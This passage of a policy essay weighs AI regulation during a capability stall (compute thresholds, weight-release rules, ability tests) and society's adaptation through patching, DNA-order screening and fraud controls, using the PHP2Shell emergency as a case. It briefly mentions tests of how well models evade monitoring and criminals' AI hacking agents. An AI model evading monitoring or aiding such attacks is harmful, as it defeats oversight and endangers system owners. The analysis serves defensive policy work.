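He recommends acting early because there is no visible point of no return. Governments could not tell in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which training run will produce a dangerous model. This is a good reason to start tracking chips, which is fairly cheap, but a weaker reason to restrict research, which would have large downsides now and guard against a danger whose timing nobody can predict.

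Aarne and Petrie answer the point about algorithms differently. They expect companies with a lot of compute to benefit from better algorithms too, stay ahead, and use their stronger models to protect everyone else. This argument holds while the frontier is moving, and it would mostly hold if only spending froze. But if capability froze, the companies would have no stronger models to use.

### What would stay concentrated

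Chip manufacture would remain concentrated in a few companies. A stall in AI capability would not make advanced factories easier to build, and lower demand might lead some companies to cancel planned ones. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. But China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari warns that the concentration could erode before the stronger checks are ready.

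Large data centres would also remain visible. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, the five AI developers with the most compute probably held less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A government that watched only those five would miss most of the chips that someone could use to restart progress.

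If capability froze, large training runs would become rarer, and a compute threshold would work more like an alarm. Any company that attempted a much larger run would be trying to end the stall, so officials would have good reason to look at it. But if a breakthrough came from a method that needed little compute, small groups could use it and the threshold would miss it.

Compute rules would remain mostly effective for mass inference. As Puri notes, mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones become more dangerous with scale, and so need a lot of compute. Hacking can also need a lot of compute. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each, so a thousand exploits for similarly difficult targets would take about $1 million of compute. A cloud company could notice that much more easily than a single $1,000 bill. Compute rules would do almost nothing about a virus design or a single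 fake image, because scale adds little to either.

### Regulating companies, weights or tested abilities

Rules could apply to companies instead of models. A large AI company would then have the same duties however much compute each of its models used, which would close the gap evident in Kaplan's figures. California's law does this only in part, because it uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties but covers only companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Company-based rules are easy to enforce against a few rich firms and spare the start-ups that Sacks worries about. They would become less useful in a stall, when developers with small budgets and little revenue could build models as capable as those of the large firms.

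Lawmakers could instead attach duties to the release of a model's weights, however little compute it took to train. For personal devices, release is the moment that matters most. The EU already does this in part, since it excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless it classes them as a systemic risk. But a general rule would also cover thousands of harmless models from students and hobbyists, and a foreign developer could ignore it.

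AI companies have also begun to discuss limits based on how a model performs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects that loss can stay almost the same while ability rises. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

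Loss would be an especially poor guide to the capabilities of models on personal devices. A small model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning can solve hard problems even though it predicts ordinary text worse than a large one. A limit on loss would not cover such a model, and might push developers towards that kind of training.

Anthropic would rather combine several tests of the finished system, measuring what a model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it helps build its successors. Its draft federal bill would let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that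 the company also told the governor that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk.

Tests of ability fit this scenario best, because they apply equally to a giant model and to a small one distilled from it, but they are also the most demanding option. Puri argues that they would need a regulator with enough expert staff to keep rewriting the tests, and such a body would be hard to set up and maintain. The tests would go out of date more slowly in a stall, but regulators still could not test every model that people upload. Once compute no longer indicated which models were dangerous, regulators would need another way to choose which to test. They would also have to finish testing before the developer published the weights, because a later court order could stop companies from hosting the model but would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

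## Could defences adapt in time?

If regulators can't test every model before its weights are public, some dangerous abilities will reach anyone who wants them. Society can still reduce the harm by installing software fixes, checking who orders DNA and delaying suspicious bank transfers. These defences work the same way whether the attacker's model runs in a data centre or on a laptop.

The case for relying on defences is that they get a head start, because dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest developers' models. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious people obtain these abilities a "critical period" for preparation. AI policy researcher Toner calls it an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks that trying to keep a fixed ability out of reach indefinitely would fail, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.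 She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given which capabilities exist and how they spread. It traces harm through five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and compute rules act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three. The paper's running example is a criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails to a company's staff.

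| Type of measure | Purpose | Example for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff names and contact details private |
| Defence | Make an attempt less likely to succeed | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Limit the damage after an attempt succeeds | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust the stolen files |

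Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better testing can therefore lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and developers can delay its end by holding back weights for a few months. Toner thought the buffer for one biological risk had already begun when OpenAI warned in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The laboratory trial that summer found no significant advantage for novices, so defenders probably had more time than the warning implied.

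Some capabilities may spread before defenders have time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. A good gaming card could do that much arithmetic in 12 days. If a specialised biological model of that size were dangerous, a small group could build it before any large company noticed the risk.

### What a stall does to the buffer

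A stall would reduce the defenders' workload. If two new dangerous capabilities appear each year and each defence takes three years to build, defenders have about six projects under way at once. If capability froze, the number of new threats each year would fall towards zero and defenders could finish those six projects in about three years. Toner doubts that adaptation would succeed if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A stall makes that situation less likely.

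But every threat already on the list would still reach everyone. If a capability takes B years to spread and the defence takes T years, people go unprotected for T − B years. With a buffer of 18 months and a defence that takes three years, the gap is 18 months. A stall doesn't shorten T, so the gap remains, but it happens only once for each threat. If the frontier kept advancing, a stronger model might defeat the defence soon after it was ready.

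Defenders would also lose the advantage of having better models. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz suggest using those models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that without this advantage, the outcome depends mostly on whether the capability favours attack or defence, though running more copies of the same model would still help defenders.

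A rough calculation shows how much those extra copies might help with software. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each search by a given model has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. A defender who runs the model 300 times misses a flaw with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so about five flaws remain. An attacker with a home computer who runs the same model ten times would find about ten of the original 100, but only about 0.5 of the remaining five. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that users install every fix. In practice some flaws would be much harder to find, and new versions of the program would add more. Still, in a stall, defenders could search the same code for years with tools as good as the attackers'.

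### The PHP emergency

Software defence also depends on how quickly fixes reach users, which was tested in October 2026. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). On October 21, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). The flaws affected every version since 5.4, released in 2012.

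The maintainers had planned to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready, but the information leaked. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from many of the companies involved. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, gives a timeline from the company's decoy servers, which imitate real ones to attract attackers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt from an anonymised address |
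| October 20, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive a request that resembles one of the attacks |
| October 21, 02:00–08:00 | Amazon sees exploit code and further attempts, apparently from several groups |
| October 21, 14:00 | The PHP team's scheduled time for releasing the fixes |
| October 24 | Date of the evidence that an attack succeeded against a researcher's decoy server |
| October 25 | The security company Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |

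Attackers were therefore trying to use the flaws four days before a fix existed, and Amazon could not tell how the first of them had learned the details. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw a huge rise in attempts, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, describes their success as limited. SC Media UK reported much the same in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

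The quick response may partly explain the low damage. The hosting company DreamHost applied the fixes across its whole network, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. The attack was also difficult because, according to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, it has to reach the same slot on the server repeatedly. That is easy on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The low damage can't settle that, because either the quick response or the difficulty of the attack could explain it.

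The Dream case is the most worrying. Dream's researchers described the campaign as apparently Chinese and AI-assisted. The attackers reached a network affiliated with the US government, and they combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit that gave them full control of the machines.

### Devices that nobody updates

The fixes were free, but installing them took work. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. PHP can also run inside devices whose owners have never heard of it. Kovacs's *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the network equipment makers Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet published advisories as vendors checked their products. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach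 hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls.

Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). OffSeq lists ready-made fixes for the four newest branches and fixes in source code for three older ones, which someone has to build and install. It lists none for versions 5.4 to 7.3, so anyone running those has to upgrade, find another supplier of fixes or stay vulnerable.

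A simple model shows why these machines matter so much. Let s be the share of devices that nobody ever updates, and h the time in which half of the others install a fix. After t days, the vulnerable share is

V(t) = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/h)

In the table, 10% of devices never get updates and h is ten days; both values are illustrative. The middle two rows use the earlier estimate that a home machine would need 11 to 25 days to develop a difficult browser exploit.

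| When the attack arrives | Devices still vulnerable | Share of those that will never get the fix |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 94% | 11% |
| After 11 days | 52% | 19% |
| After 25 days | 26% | 39% |
| After 5 months | 10% | nearly 100% |

Defenders need faster updates against professionals who attack within a day. Faster updates don't protect devices that never receive them, and those devices matter most when the attacker is someone with a slow home computer. Their owners have to replace them or take them off the internet. Manufacturers could also supply fixes for longer. In 2017, Microsoft issued an emergency fix for the long-retired Windows XP after the WannaCry worm had spread through hundreds of thousands of computers. It had published a fix for newer versions two months before the worm spread.

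Two other cases from 2026 suggest that the PHP emergency was unusually mild. In July the maintainers of WordPress, a program for building websites, fixed a flaw that also let attackers take over sites without a password. Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher found the flaw, says that example attack code was circulating within hours and that real attacks began in under two days. RSOC, a University of Texas security centre, gives a much shorter interval in the title of *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, and warns that attackers could get around nearly every firewall rule published in the first hours.

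The other case, in April, involved cPanel, a program for managing web servers. Attackers had probably found the flaw on their own and used it for up to 64 days before the fix, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel Zero Day Was Active for 64 Days Before Anyone Knew* (2026). Daily Security Review's *One Zero-Day, 40,000 Servers* reports more than 40,000 compromised systems, out of an estimated 1.5 million reachable from the internet. Neither report establishes that the attackers used AI. A head start in AI capability helps defenders only if someone uses the AI to check the software in time.

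Decoy servers can detect attacks wherever the attacker's model runs. CJ Moses of Amazon says that in October and early November 2026 the company's decoys captured requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework. Some requests contained the agents' working memory from earlier campaigns. Defenders could learn from this evidence without help from a model provider.

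### Biology

Toner and Pilz et al. both recommend controls on the supplies that a biological attack needs, especially made-to-order DNA. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Because these checks happen at the supplier, they work even if the customer planned everything with an offline model.

Screening of DNA orders had serious gaps before AI made the problem more urgent. In a test published in 2024, a group led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to screening rules for federally funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one, more for political reasons than technical ones.

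If an attack got past these controls, early detection and protective equipment such as masks would have to slow the outbreak until a vaccine arrived. In 2020, the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine that had completed large trials came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, even though the US government alone spent more than $10 billion on the effort. The G7 governments have since backed a target of 100 days. Even in that time, cases that doubled every three days could grow from one to billions if nothing slowed them.

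Stockpiles can be ready before an attack, and masks work even against unidentified respiratory viruses. In early 2020, however, the US emergency stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The US does keep enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, so governments can prepare for a specific threat when they take it seriously.

Heim and Pilz warn that biology may greatly favour the attacker. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Distribution is also a problem, because a vaccine has to be manufactured and injected into one person at a time, while a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. But the attacker still needs skill, a laboratory and materials, and DNA screening can make the materials harder to get. A stall would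 give governments time to improve screening and fill stockpiles before strong models reached home computers, but it would do little to reduce the attacker's advantage once an outbreak had begun.

### Fraud

Defenders have no time left to prepare for AI-enabled fraud, because small models can already write convincing messages and imitate voices. Defences therefore have to make deception less profitable, and most of them don't depend on recognising AI. For example, a company can require a second employee to confirm any large transfer by calling a known number, which costs little and also works against human impostors.

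Rules that cover a whole industry take longer. In December 2019 the United States passed a law requiring phone companies to verify the numbers that callers display, since fraudsters often fake them. Large companies had until June 2021, and some small ones until June 2023. The check confirms the number but not whether the caller is honest. In Britain, a regulator decided in June 2023 that banks must refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, and the rule took effect in October 2024. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments and close criminals' accounts.

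Identity checks may need the most change, because a bank that recognises customers by voice or short video can mistake a fake for the real person. Banks can use a cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone instead. Watching for manipulation inside conversations would be harder to justify because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, it may require monitoring people's private communications.

A stall would probably help fraud defence more than any other kind of defence. Fakes would no longer improve much, and regulators could adjust the rules over several years without facing a new technique each time.

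### Comparing the times

The lags measured for open-weight models and personal devices give a rough standard for judging how fast each defence has to be.

| Defence | Time it takes | Comparison with the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Updating supported web servers | Days to weeks | Much shorter than the 4–7 months by which open-weight models trail in hacking |
| Replacing devices that get no updates | Often many years | Longer than the 13–27 months before a model as good as GLM-5.3 might fit on a gaming card |
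| Filling a mask stockpile | Months to years, once funded | Could fit within the one to two years by which gaming cards trail the frontier |
| Developing a vaccine | 11 months in 2020 | Starts only after the pathogen is known, so the lag hardly matters |
| Verifying phone numbers | 18–42 months | Too late, since home computers can already imitate voices |
| Making banks refund victims | 16 months after the decision | Also late, but useful at any level of AI |

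Frontier capabilities reach open-weight models on rented servers before they reach home computers, so defenders' time to adapt runs out in two stages. For exploit-writing, the first stage ended with the release of GLM-5.3. Defenders are now in the second stage, in which an attacker still has to rent a server to run a model with that capability.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics doubt that societies use a buffer well. Bernardi and colleagues note that people may not understand the risk, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. They give smoking as an example, since governments took decades to act after the harm was widely understood. The mask shortage of 2020 fits the pattern, because experts had warned of a pandemic for years.

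The sceptics also object that averages hide the defenders who adapt last. A large bank can run the best models on its own code every night, but a village clinic may have one part-time technician, and a poor country may have no agency that tracks outbreaks. Small phone companies got two more years than large ones to verify numbers, and fraudsters could use the networks that were slower to comply. In a stall, the defenders left behind would face attackers with near-frontier tools for years, and a gap in one country's biological defences can endanger people everywhere.

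The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that a system modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient against AI-assisted chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because offline use is hard to detect. This is a reason to move towards adaptation, though defenders would have less warning. Toner accepts much of the sceptics' case and says her strategy may fail if buffers are short, critical industries are slow to change, or a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. All three could still happen during a stall.

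The objections are strongest for biology and for devices that nobody updates. They are weaker for well-maintained software, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers and distribute a fix in a day. They support delaying the release of weights for dangerous new capabilities, provided governments use the extra months to prepare, but they don't make restriction a better long-term plan, because models already published can't be recalled.

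Several measurements could show which side is closer to the truth. For software, researchers could run the same model over the same widely used programs every few months. If adaptation is working, each round should find fewer serious flaws, and building a working exploit should cost more. Researchers could also check how long fixes had been available for the flaws used in real break-ins. If most had been available for months, the problem is installation, which better models for defenders won't solve.

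In biology, governments could repeat Esvelt's test every year and publish how many suppliers ship the order. They could also rerun the laboratory trial with newer models and more participants, since the first was too small to detect a moderate effect. Fraud losses per person could be compared between countries that make banks refund victims and those that don't. All of these figures should be broken down by organisation size and national income, because the sceptics could be right about places such as a clinic with an old server even while national totals improve.
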